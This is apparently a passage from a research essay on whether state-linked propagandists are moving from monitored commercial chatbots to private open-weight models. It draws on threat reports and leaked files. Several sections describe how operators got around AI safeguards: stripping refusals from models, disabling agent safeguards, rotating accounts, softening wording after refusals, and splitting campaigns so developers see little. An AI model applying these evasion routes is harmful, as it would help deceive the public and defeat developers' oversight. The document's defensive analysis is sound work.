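Together these make a strong case that Dougan runs private models, but the evidence for which models he runs is much weaker. Recorded Future picked the two most popular uncensored versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters because it assumed CopyCop would use a popular one. In its summary, it says CopyCop is "likely" using both versions, but in the detailed section it says only that one of them is "potentially" in use. It also calls the underlying model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others, and it acknowledges that the knowledge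 cutoff a model reports can be inexact.

Dougan's statements also need to be treated with some caution. His network registered a parody of NewsGuard, a company that had exposed it, so he may enjoy misleading researchers. But the script and the login page are harder to explain as a joke, and the claim about GRU money did not come from him.

### Why CopyCop left

Dougan gave a reason at the Moscow roundtable, where he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for models trained from the Russian perspective. He seems to have been frustrated by pushback from Western chatbots. That doesn't fit the DCWeekly notes very well, since the model there had apparently written what the operators wanted. Dougan may have met more resistance from later models, or may have objected to a subtler slant in their output.

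Fear of exposure could have contributed to Dougan's move to private models. The note naming OpenAI gave the company a reason to look for the account, and OpenAI was publishing threat reports by early 2024. But no source mentions a ban, and Dougan has talked publicly about the private models, which would be odd if he had moved to them for secrecy.

Saving money is a less likely motive. Suppose 300 sites each publish 20 articles a day, and each article takes 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At late-2026 prices, a month's 180,000 articles would cost about $2,300 with GPT-6.2 Sol or $115 with Luna, compared with roughly $200 to rent a consumer graphics card that can run a small Llama model. Hosted models cost more in 2024, so running a private model probably saved more then, but someone with a military intelligence service paying for the servers had little need to save money.

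Recorded Future thinks CopyCop's writing got worse when it switched to an open-weight model with its refusals removed, because removing refusals can also make a model worse at following instructions. Some CopyCop articles include generated text saying that the source text was unclear, and others end with a comment on how objective the rewrite is. But DCWeekly published similar mistakes while using OpenAI's model, so the main cause may be that nobody reads the articles before they go online.

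Most of CopyCop's websites are filler that nobody needs to read. Of 35 American-themed sites it registered in January 2025, only six had carried one of its invented stories or drawn any mention on social media by the time of Recorded Future's report. The stories that spread depend on fake interviews, deepfakes and friendly influencers. CopyCop set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025 and added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages. Recorded Future still considered its impact significant compared with other Russian networks, so using a weak private model evidently hasn't held it back.

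### The plan that ChatGPT refused

The Chinese police teams behind the "cyber special operations" may also have private models, but the evidence comes from one person who was using ChatGPT at the time.

In mid-October 2025, this user brought ChatGPT a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. It had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi;
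- attack Takaichi's position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents;
- stir up anger about the cost of living;
- accuse Takaichi of far-right sympathies;
- direct public anger at American tariffs instead of at China;
- spread favorable accounts of life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report that covered the first five parts and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

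OpenAI found accounts that matched this description, many of them created in late October. One X account posted five tweets with the campaign's hashtag on November 19. In January, the same account had insulted Li Ying and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The ChatGPT user had named both as targets, so the Takaichi campaign was probably part of the wider program the user described. The campaign reached hardly anyone, and the most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views.

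The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The user already had a detailed plan and wanted help refining it, so the operators could do without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's evidence does not establish that a local Chinese model took over. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, but they could have come from other companies' models, private models or ordinary staff. If one province really had 300 operators, they could have written the whole campaign by hand.

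The monthly report about experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 also listed YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images and can't write comments, so at least some of the experiments were probably about surveillance. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim. The claim is more believable because OpenAI had previously caught users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

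### Private models for the campaign, ChatGPT for the paperwork

If the user was telling the truth, the police teams used local models for the monitoring and the posts, and a hosted model to improve the plans and reports. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) described part of this pattern more widely, noting that several reports over the summer of 2025 had described China-linked propagandists using AI to draft internal reports for the party-state.

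This is the wrong way round for anyone who wants to stay hidden. Once an organization has a private model running, it should send a task to a hosted model only if

*v* > *qK*,

where *v* is now what the hosted model adds on that one task, *q* is the chance that this task leads to exposure, and *K* is still the cost of exposure. Suppose ChatGPT saves ten minutes on a status report, worth 83 cents at $5 an hour, and one such report in 1,000 gives the operation away. Using ChatGPT then makes sense only if exposure would cost less than about $830. For a short comment, suppose the saving is one minute and the chance of exposure is one in 50,000. The limit is then about $4,200. These numbers are invented, but a status report reveals so much more than a comment that a careful office would move its reports to the private model first.

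The police user may have had no access to the local models, perhaps because technicians had set them up for bulk work without a chat interface. The division of labor would then reflect only which tools each person could use, rather than a deliberate plan.

It would make sense for an operation to make the same split deliberately. It could use a private model for anything that a commercial model refuses or that names its employer, and use the commercial model for harmless-looking jobs such as translating a news article. The commercial model's developer would then see very little of the operation. No published case looks like this, but a well-run operation of this kind would be unlikely to get caught.

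### GoLaxy's leaked documents

The evidence about GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells influence technology, comes from its own files, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University disclosed in the New York Times in August 2025. (This is not the Goldstein of the 2023 paper on language models and influence operations.) The files run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), and describe a product called GoPro, or the "Intelligent Propaganda System".

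The documents describe a system that collects information from social media profiles and writes content tailored to its targets. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy used DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model, among other tools, to create synthetic personas.

The company's relationship to the state is less clear. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, founded it, but that direct government control has not been publicly confirmed. GoLaxy calls itself a private enterprise in the files. According to The Record, the files also show nearly 1,000 employees and include claims of ties to both military and civilian intelligence. Benson was "very skeptical" at first. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) still says only that the firm "claims to have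 worked for" Chinese intelligence and military bodies.

Other evidence suggests that GoLaxy's internal documents contain sales talk. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, compared them with company websites, procurement records and Chinese press reports. GoLaxy's systems for automatically producing and spreading comments, reposts and likes seemed to be largely in testing. The fake accounts that researchers found in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. Across the industry, most systems still depended on people who used software to assign tasks and track comments.

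The documents also don't show where the model ran. GoLaxy could have downloaded DeepSeek's model or paid DeepSeek to host it. Ohlberg reports that Chinese companies build DeepSeek-R1 directly into products and also use it as the basis for their own models, and the second use requires access to the model's parameters. For GoLaxy, the difference between downloading and hosting hardly matters, since no American company would see the prompts in either case.

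GoLaxy is therefore a doubtful case of self-hosting, and it isn't a case of migration, since nothing suggests that it ever relied on ChatGPT. It does show that an open-weight model can also reach propagandists as part of a product they buy. Thousands of Chinese government offices buy software for monitoring public opinion, and Ohlberg found that even authorities in small cities now want suppliers who can cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts. If the model comes with the product, these offices don't need their own technicians.

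### The agent campaigns of 2026

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had begun to run whole influence campaigns with AI agents built on Chinese open-weight models (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). An agent is a program in which a model operates other software and carries out a series of tasks by itself. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would have prevented this.

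The report relied on American officials who were not authorized to speak publicly and on security researchers with knowledge of the campaigns. They called the campaigns crude and said that the Iranian and Chinese ones were state-backed and that two others came from private Israeli companies. Almost nothing is public about the Chinese campaign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, summarizing the report, adds only that officials said China had tested the same methods.

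Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) almost certainly describes the same Iranian network as the Times report. According to the fuller text of the Times report, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the fake accounts posed as Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, spread views hostile to the Republican Party and had nearly 80,000 followers. The network Meta describes had the same habits and about 79,400 followers.

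But Meta reported much less. It removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts and said that some of their content was AI-generated, but it did not mention agents or open-weight models. Thirty-one Instagram accounts with about 2,500 followers each look more like carefully run meme pages than the work of hundreds of bots. The officials may have seen intelligence that Meta lacked or chose not to publish, and the network may have had many more accounts on X and TikTok. Until someone publishes that evidence, the claim that this campaign ran on a Chinese model depends on officials whom nobody can question.

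The best-supported part of the story concerns IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek confirmed that the firm had used DeepSeek to control fake accounts that commented for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. Sellek said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the firm bought had worked, and that the agents had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

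Sellek described this as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that Sellek also said the model had chosen its own topics and wording, and that the firm should have told the platforms about the experiment. A Meta spokesperson called it an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms. Posting for and against the same politician fits a test better than a campaign for a client, but it would also fit an attempt to provoke arguments or a demonstration for future customers.

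Operators have a stronger reason to leave commercial models when they use agents than when they only generate short comments. A developer can't easily tell that a political comment is for a fake account, but an agent that opens hundreds of accounts leaves little doubt. A hosted model might refuse the task, or the developer might notice and cut off the operator's access halfway through the campaign.

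Still, some automated networks use someone else's service. Meta removed a network of 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts run by an Israeli influence-for-hire business. The business had connected its fake accounts to "one AI-platform's API" to mass-produce comments. That wording suggests a hosted model, though Meta doesn't name the model, and the platform could have been hosting an open-weight one. The network's targets included France, Togo and Angola but not Israel, so it was probably not IntelEye's.

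Agent campaigns also still seem rare. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, found between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts each for Russia and China on X from 2024 to 2026, with no major increase. The company concluded that these operators were not widely using agents to open accounts, perhaps because they lacked the skills or because X was good at stopping them. They were reusing old accounts instead.

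### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the Chinese agent campaign, about which too little is known.

| Case | Volume | State funding | Earlier refusal or ban | Technical staff | Evidence for a private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | At least 300 sites in 2025 | GRU, reportedly | None published | Dougan | Strong |
| "Cyber special operations" | Over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, in one update | Police | ChatGPT refused one plan | Unknown | One user's claim |
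| GoLaxy | Unknown; accounts at an early stage | State-founded company; claims state clients | None known | Many, probably, among nearly 1,000 employees | Leaked files name DeepSeek, but not where it ran |
| Iranian agents | 35 accounts on Meta's platforms | Yes, according to unnamed officials | None known | Unknown | Unnamed officials |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 working accounts | None known | None known | Founders from a spyware firm | Co-founder confirms DeepSeek, but not where it ran |

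State funding is the most common feature of these operators, but some who stayed on commercial chatbots had it too. They include the Iranian propaganda bodies that used Claude and "cyber special operations", whose user was still on ChatGPT after the teams had reportedly tried local models. Funding probably makes a switch possible but doesn't give operators a reason to make it.

Operators with no technical help will find it hard to leave commercial chatbots, but even those with plenty may not bother. CopyCop shows that an operation doesn't need a large technical department, since Dougan seems to have handled much of the technology personally. The Emirati-linked user who targeted the Muslim Brotherhood was able to set up a private platform, but still connected it to Claude.

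There is no published case of a ban driving an operator to a private model. "Stop News" returned to OpenAI after a ban, and the operator of "A2Z" turned up on Claude. The police user also soon returned to ChatGPT after it refused a request about Takaichi. Some operators may still have moved to private models without the developers knowing. The closest thing to a stated reason for switching is Dougan's complaint about Western bias, which concerns what the models would write rather than monitoring.

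The type of work matters more than the volume. The Iranian network was tiny, at least on Meta's platforms, while operators on ChatGPT have asked for comments in large batches. CopyCop and IntelEye had automated a repetitive job and wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to do it. The people in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports mostly typed their requests by hand and switched between comments, translations, spreadsheets and memos all day. A private model suits automated work because someone can set it up once and leave it running. It is less attractive for varied work done by hand, where the operator would notice every weakness.

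This pattern is tentative because it rests on five cases, some of them doubtful. The known users of private models also became known in unusual ways. Dougan gave interviews, GoLaxy's files leaked, and the Chinese police user told ChatGPT. A discreet team that uses a private model for its memos would leave no such trace.

The timing suggests that the release of capable Chinese models also played a part. CopyCop moved to an open-weight model in 2023 or 2024 and apparently chose Llama, which is American. The other four cases all involve Chinese models, and the two that used DeepSeek-R1 or a close relative came to light within about a year of its release in early 2025. A police force or state contractor in China had good reasons not to build its work around an American model, even a free one. DeepSeek and Qwen gave it a capable domestic alternative, which may have done more to start the experiments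 than anything in a threat report.

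## What each explanation predicts about migration

Most of the explanations can account for most of the fifteen state-linked cases, so those cases provide little evidence for choosing between them. The explanations differ more clearly in which operators they predict will move to private models, when, and for which tasks. The table gives a testable prediction for each explanation.

| Explanation | What migration should follow | Would count for it | Would count against it | Evidence to December 2026 |
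|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better commercial models | The narrowing quality gap, starting with plain text and ending with video and complex agent work | Short comments vanish from threat reports while agent work stays | Agent work leaves first, or short comments stay | Mostly against |
| Less effort | The arrival of easy packaged tools | Small teams leave soon after such tools appear | Small teams stay although private models are as easy to use | Unclear |
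| Cost of exposure | Bans, refusals and identity checks | Banned operators turn up on private models | Banned operators just open new accounts | Mixed |
| Contractors and careless staff | Decisions by principals, so it comes in jumps | A contractor switches when its client supplies servers or names a tool in the contract | Contractors leave gradually, with no change in their orders | For, but in very few cases |
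| Selection | Much of it has already happened | Operations found by other means mostly use private models | They mostly use hosted models | Weakly for |

Some developments fit more than one explanation. For example, a good Chinese model with its own chat window would narrow the quality gap and save effort, so a wave of departures after its release would support both explanations. The order in which operators move their tasks, and what happened to them just before they left, are more useful than the date for distinguishing the explanations.

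### How the predictions have done so far

The quality explanation has predicted migration least accurately. Both groups of likely Chinese accounts that OpenAI reported in June 2026 were still asking ChatGPT for short comments, which should have been the first task to move to open models. Agent work should have been the last. According to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), however, the 2026 campaigns that used Chinese open-weight models were among the first known to use agents for nearly the whole process. CopyCop also switched early, when open models were much further behind.

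The explanation's supporters could answer that those agent campaigns were crude, and that people with harder jobs stayed. One group that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had a shared Claude agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. That takes more skill than posting memes, but the group was not working for a state, and one example is weak evidence. Meta found AI-generated video in networks linked to Russia and Iran and in the work of firms for hire, but it did not say which models had made the video, so these cases can't test the explanation yet.

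If effort were the main obstacle, small teams should have started leaving commercial chatbots once desktop programs made private models easy to run. No small state-linked team is known to have switched, but small teams would also be the hardest to detect if they did. Some evidence suggests that setting up a private model is still an obstacle. In October 2025, CyberScoop reported that accounts with the hallmarks of Chinese state hacking had asked ChatGPT how to set up the same workflows with DeepSeek. The users seem to have wanted an alternative and needed help setting it up. Nobody has reported whether they switched.

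The exposure explanation has some support from Anthropic. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some actors had switched to open-source models when safeguards or account bans made Claude too much trouble to use (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Klein was discussing surveillance and gave no numbers, so his remark doesn't show how often propagandists switch. It also doesn't separate actors who left because of bans, which may expose a whole operation, from those who left because refusals wasted their time and who may not care about exposure at all.

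Other operators worked around obstacles. "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT after a ban. One person in Bangladesh, who invented news for supporters of an opposition party, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. When Claude refused requests from the Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia, the user negotiated milder wording and continued. These operators evidently found it easier to change accounts or wording than to switch models.

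Identity checks have not been properly tested. Iranian users got past Anthropic's phone verification with foreign numbers, which are easy to buy. A stricter check would be a better test, especially if one company introduced it before its competitors. Operators who then moved to a competitor would be avoiding the check, but a move to private models might mean they were avoiding monitoring altogether.

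The contractor explanation fits the few moves that are documented in detail. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for CopyCop's servers. In Mali, according to Axios, one consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathered data from mobile phone companies and compiled dossiers on people. The government ended up running the system locally with other models. Axios does not say whether the government had planned this from the start or did it because Anthropic banned the consultant. If it was planned, Mali is a good example of a principal taking over the choice of tools. If the ban prompted it, the case fits the exposure explanation instead.

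Iran doesn't fit the contractor explanation well. The state had been building its own AI platform, yet people working for three of its propaganda bodies used Claude. Perhaps none of them had access to the platform, but providing a private tool doesn't guarantee that staff will use it.

If the selection view is right, operations whose models became known without the developer's help should mostly use private models. CopyCop, GoLaxy, IntelEye and the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns all reportedly used open-weight models, while only DCWeekly apparently used OpenAI's. This five-to-one split seems to fit, but GoLaxy and IntelEye may have paid someone else to host their models, so those may not have been private. The sample is also biased, this time towards open models. Agents running on Chinese models were news, so officials and reporters had a reason to mention the model. When a platform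 removes an ordinary network whose text came from ChatGPT, usually only OpenAI can identify the model.

### The case for lasting mixed use

OpenAI observed in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The Chinese police teams may already have done so, if the user was telling the truth about the teams' local models.

This arrangement could last. When a commercial model refuses abusive work, staff have a reason to move it to a private one, but refusals give them no reason to move a translation or a spreadsheet. Those tasks look harmless, and the chatbot saves time on them immediately. Under the earlier decision rule, an operator who weighed the risk of each task would move revealing paperwork first, but the published cases suggest that few operators think this way.

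Computer code is probably the strongest reason to expect operators to mix commercial and private models, because they need to write a program only once. The Turkish company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts on X. Someone could build such a system with the best commercial model and then connect it to a private model that writes the posts. The commercial model's developer would see the system being built but not how it was used, and a ban after the program was finished would be too late to stop the campaign. Mali's surveillance system followed roughly this course.

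It is less clear that bulk writing is moving away from hosted models. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The operator in Bangladesh used a script to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude at a time. Anthropic mentions no refusals in either case. Neither operation had an established link to a state, but both suggest that volume alone doesn't drive people to private models. If operators do commonly split their work between hosted and private models, they are more likely to divide it by what commercial models refuse than by volume.

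### Whether better agents could bring operators back

Operators who have left might return if commercial agents became much better at running campaigns. Quality matters more for agents than for single posts because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent has to complete *n* steps in a row and succeeds at each one with probability *p*. Its chance of finishing without an error is

*pⁿ*.

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, but with a 98% success rate per step it finishes 67% of the time. A difference in model quality too small to notice in a tweet could therefore nearly double the number of fake accounts an agent sets up and maintains. IntelEye bought about 10,000 accounts, but its DeepSeek agents operated only about 1,000. A better model might have managed more, though poor-quality accounts may also explain the low number.

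Anthropic tested how well its Mythos Preview model could run influence campaigns, using two scenarios with 70 success criteria each. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, by hugobowne, reports that the model did better than earlier models but still needed a person to direct most of the steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks or coordinate the delivery of content by itself. The version with full safety training refused both scenarios from the start and completed almost nothing.

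That refusal is the main problem with the forecast. However capable a model is, it completes none of the tasks it refuses, so a downloaded model that makes mistakes is more useful. Operators could split a campaign into innocent-looking jobs, but they would then have to plan and connect the jobs themselves, which is the work they wanted the agent to do. Some agent work does get through, as it did for the group that impersonated the Iranian activist, but that group still had a committee to approve content and people to correct it.

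The advantage may also be brief. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Chinese companies release capable open models every few months. An operator who needs a fixed level of ability could return to a commercial agent and switch back to an open model within the year. Only an operator who always needs the best available agent would have reason to stay with the commercial one.

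China's government could keep propagandists on monitored commercial chatbots for longer. Its standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release open models and how others reuse them. Strict rules could slow the supply of these models to Russia and Iran, whose own models are weaker. Operators could still use the models they have already downloaded, so the rules would affect the quality of the models they can get in the future. If Russian operators then went back to ChatGPT for difficult work, the evidence for the quality explanation would be much stronger than it is now.

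### What forecasters have said

In 2025, TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* argued that hosted models are poorly suited to sustained operations because their owners can detect users, limit them or shut them out. It predicted that serious operators would use small local models instead and that periodic threat reports would miss the activity that mattered. It expected results as early as 2026.

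King's College London's *AI propaganda factories* describes an experiment with a fully automatic system, run on a powerful laptop with models such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3. One model wrote posts in the voice of an assigned persona, another graded them, and a controller decided which ones to publish. The personas kept to their assigned ideology, and expressed it more strongly in a back-and-forth exchange than in a first reply. The experiment showed that a private system was feasible, but not that anyone would believe the posts or that a propaganda office would go to the trouble of building one.

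The agent campaigns of 2026 match the forecast in timing and in the models used. But the same article's claim that closed commercial models were "unlikely to be used operationally" was wrong, unless "Dark Clark" and the Iranian propaganda bodies don't count as serious actors. One could exclude them, but that would make the forecast very hard to disprove.

In the March 2026 paper, Hanhijärvi calls it highly likely that operators linked to China will keep developing their skills with domestic tools while Russia lags behind, though cooperation with China could help Russia later. This forecast is easier to check than one about all operators, because it implies that Chinese operators should disappear from American threat reports before Russian operators do. They had not disappeared by June 2026. The October report covered only Russia and Iran, but one report without a Chinese case is too little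 to establish a trend.

Others expect private models to spread widely because they are available. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* describes a Russian system that produced over a thousand synthetic videos, and argues that a free Chinese model now makes similar methods available to any actor. But availability is a poor predictor of adoption. Most governments could have used downloadable models in 2023, yet some of those governments' employees were using Claude in 2026.

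Several forecasts cover agents but not who will host them. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that agents would give Russian networks more autonomy and scale. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the New York Times that agents could become better at passing for human users, according to Al Bayan. In August 2026, Meta had not yet seen agents deployed extensively, but thought defenders' current advantage would probably not last indefinitely.

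American officials also worry about commercial models. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that foreign adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns, and that officials feared they would do so again before the November elections. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the intelligence committee, emphasized that these tools help operators plan and choose audiences. Under the mixed-use forecast, operators would keep using hosted models for that kind of work. If Warner and TechLetters are both right, operators will write posts with private models and use commercial ones to help decide where to send them.

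### Indicators that outsiders could track

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate these forecasts:

- Returns after bans. The known return rate for OpenAI's first 40 or so networks is about 5%. A lower rate could mean that bans drive operators to private models or out of business. It would take a long time to notice, because even at an unchanged 5% there is a 13% chance of seeing no returns among the next 40 networks. Developers would also have to pool their records, because a banned operator may turn up on another company's model.
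- The share of reported cases limited to office tasks. Among the fifteen state-linked cases, only "cyber special operations" comes close, since its user brought planning and status reports to ChatGPT but apparently no posts. "Dark Clark" was mostly paperwork. If mixed use is spreading, there should be more cases like these and fewer requests for bulk comments.
- The models behind operations that someone other than a developer discovered. Meta says that every deceptive network in its August 2026 report used some generative AI it could identify. Even a rough division of such networks into hosted, private and unknown would help, provided the "unknown" column was not left out of the percentages.
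- Leaked contracts, budgets and tenders. A contract that specifies a private model would show that the principal made the choice, and its date would show whether the choice came before or after a ban. Chinese procurement notices are partly public, so researchers could search those now without waiting for a leak.

An increase in office-only cases may partly reflect detection bias, because users who upload internal documents are easier to catch. A rough way to gauge this bias is to compare the paperwork share among users identified through outside tips with the share among users the developer found itself.

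### Why fewer reports could mean two things

Suppose *A* operations use language models in a year, a share *h* of them use hosted ones, and the public learns of a fraction *d* of the hosted operations. The number of cases in threat reports is then

*N* = *Ahd*.

If there were 100 operations, 60 of them used hosted models, and developers reported half of those, there would be 30 reported cases. If only 15 appeared the following year, the number of operations might have halved, or the hosted share might have fallen to 30% while the amount of propaganda stayed the same. Operators might instead have stopped uploading memos, so that developers caught a quarter of the hosted operations rather than half. Or developers might have published less of what they found.

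There is less propaganda only in the first case, but a developer might be tempted to claim credit in all of them. Takedowns by social media platforms offer a partial check, since they don't depend on the model. If takedowns stayed level while developers' reports halved, activity probably hadn't fallen. To distinguish migration from better concealment, developers would still have to search their records for text from the networks that platforms had removed.

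A single event can affect several of these numbers, as Iran's internet blackouts show. Recorded Future (2026) says the blackouts leave significant gaps in what outsiders can learn about the country's use of AI. A blackout may also stop some operators from reaching ChatGPT or posting anything. A few months of little observed activity from Iran could therefore reflect less actual activity, less access to hosted models and less visibility all at once.

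### What defenders lose when operators leave

If propagandists moved their work to private machines, defenders would lose their earliest warning. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and it would no longer have that chance. Defenders would also lose the drafts, managers' instructions and staff reports, which are often the best evidence of who is involved and what they want.

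Platforms would lose tips as well. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after reviewing information from OpenAI. It removed 24 accounts and pages, with about 400 followers in total and around $6,400 in advertising spending. It also discovered that the operators had placed research papers by fictitious authors on academic websites. Meta might eventually have found such a small network without the tip, but it would have had to pick it out from billions of accounts.

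Much of the remaining evidence doesn't depend on the text. Meta says it identified the networks in its August report through behavior, technical signals and connections between accounts, although all the networks used AI. Meta has an interest in saying its methods work, and it can't count the networks it missed. The IntelEye case provides some support, though. According to Ynet, a Meta spokesperson said automated systems had removed most of the firm's accounts. Those accounts belonged to agents running on an open model.

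Automated campaigns leave traces of their own. TechLetters recommends looking for bursts of nearly simultaneous replies, recurring phrases and unusually regular response times. An operator can replace a model in an afternoon, but servers, browser software and posting schedules take longer to change. Investigators can use these traces to connect accounts even if they never learn which model wrote the posts.

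Governments can intercept communications and seize servers, which may reveal the model and the people using it. The intelligence agencies that investigated the 2026 agent campaigns could apparently learn things Meta did not publish. But American capacity for this work has shrunk. Dean Jackson said in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that the government may have dismantled much of its ability to monitor influence operations.

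Academic researchers can still follow the stories themselves. In the work that interview discusses, a Clemson University team tracked invented claims about President Zelensky, from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516, through social media and into Google searches. This method can show whether a campaign changed what people searched for, which a developer's records cannot. It doesn't require access to prompts, so it would work equally well if every operator had moved to a private model.
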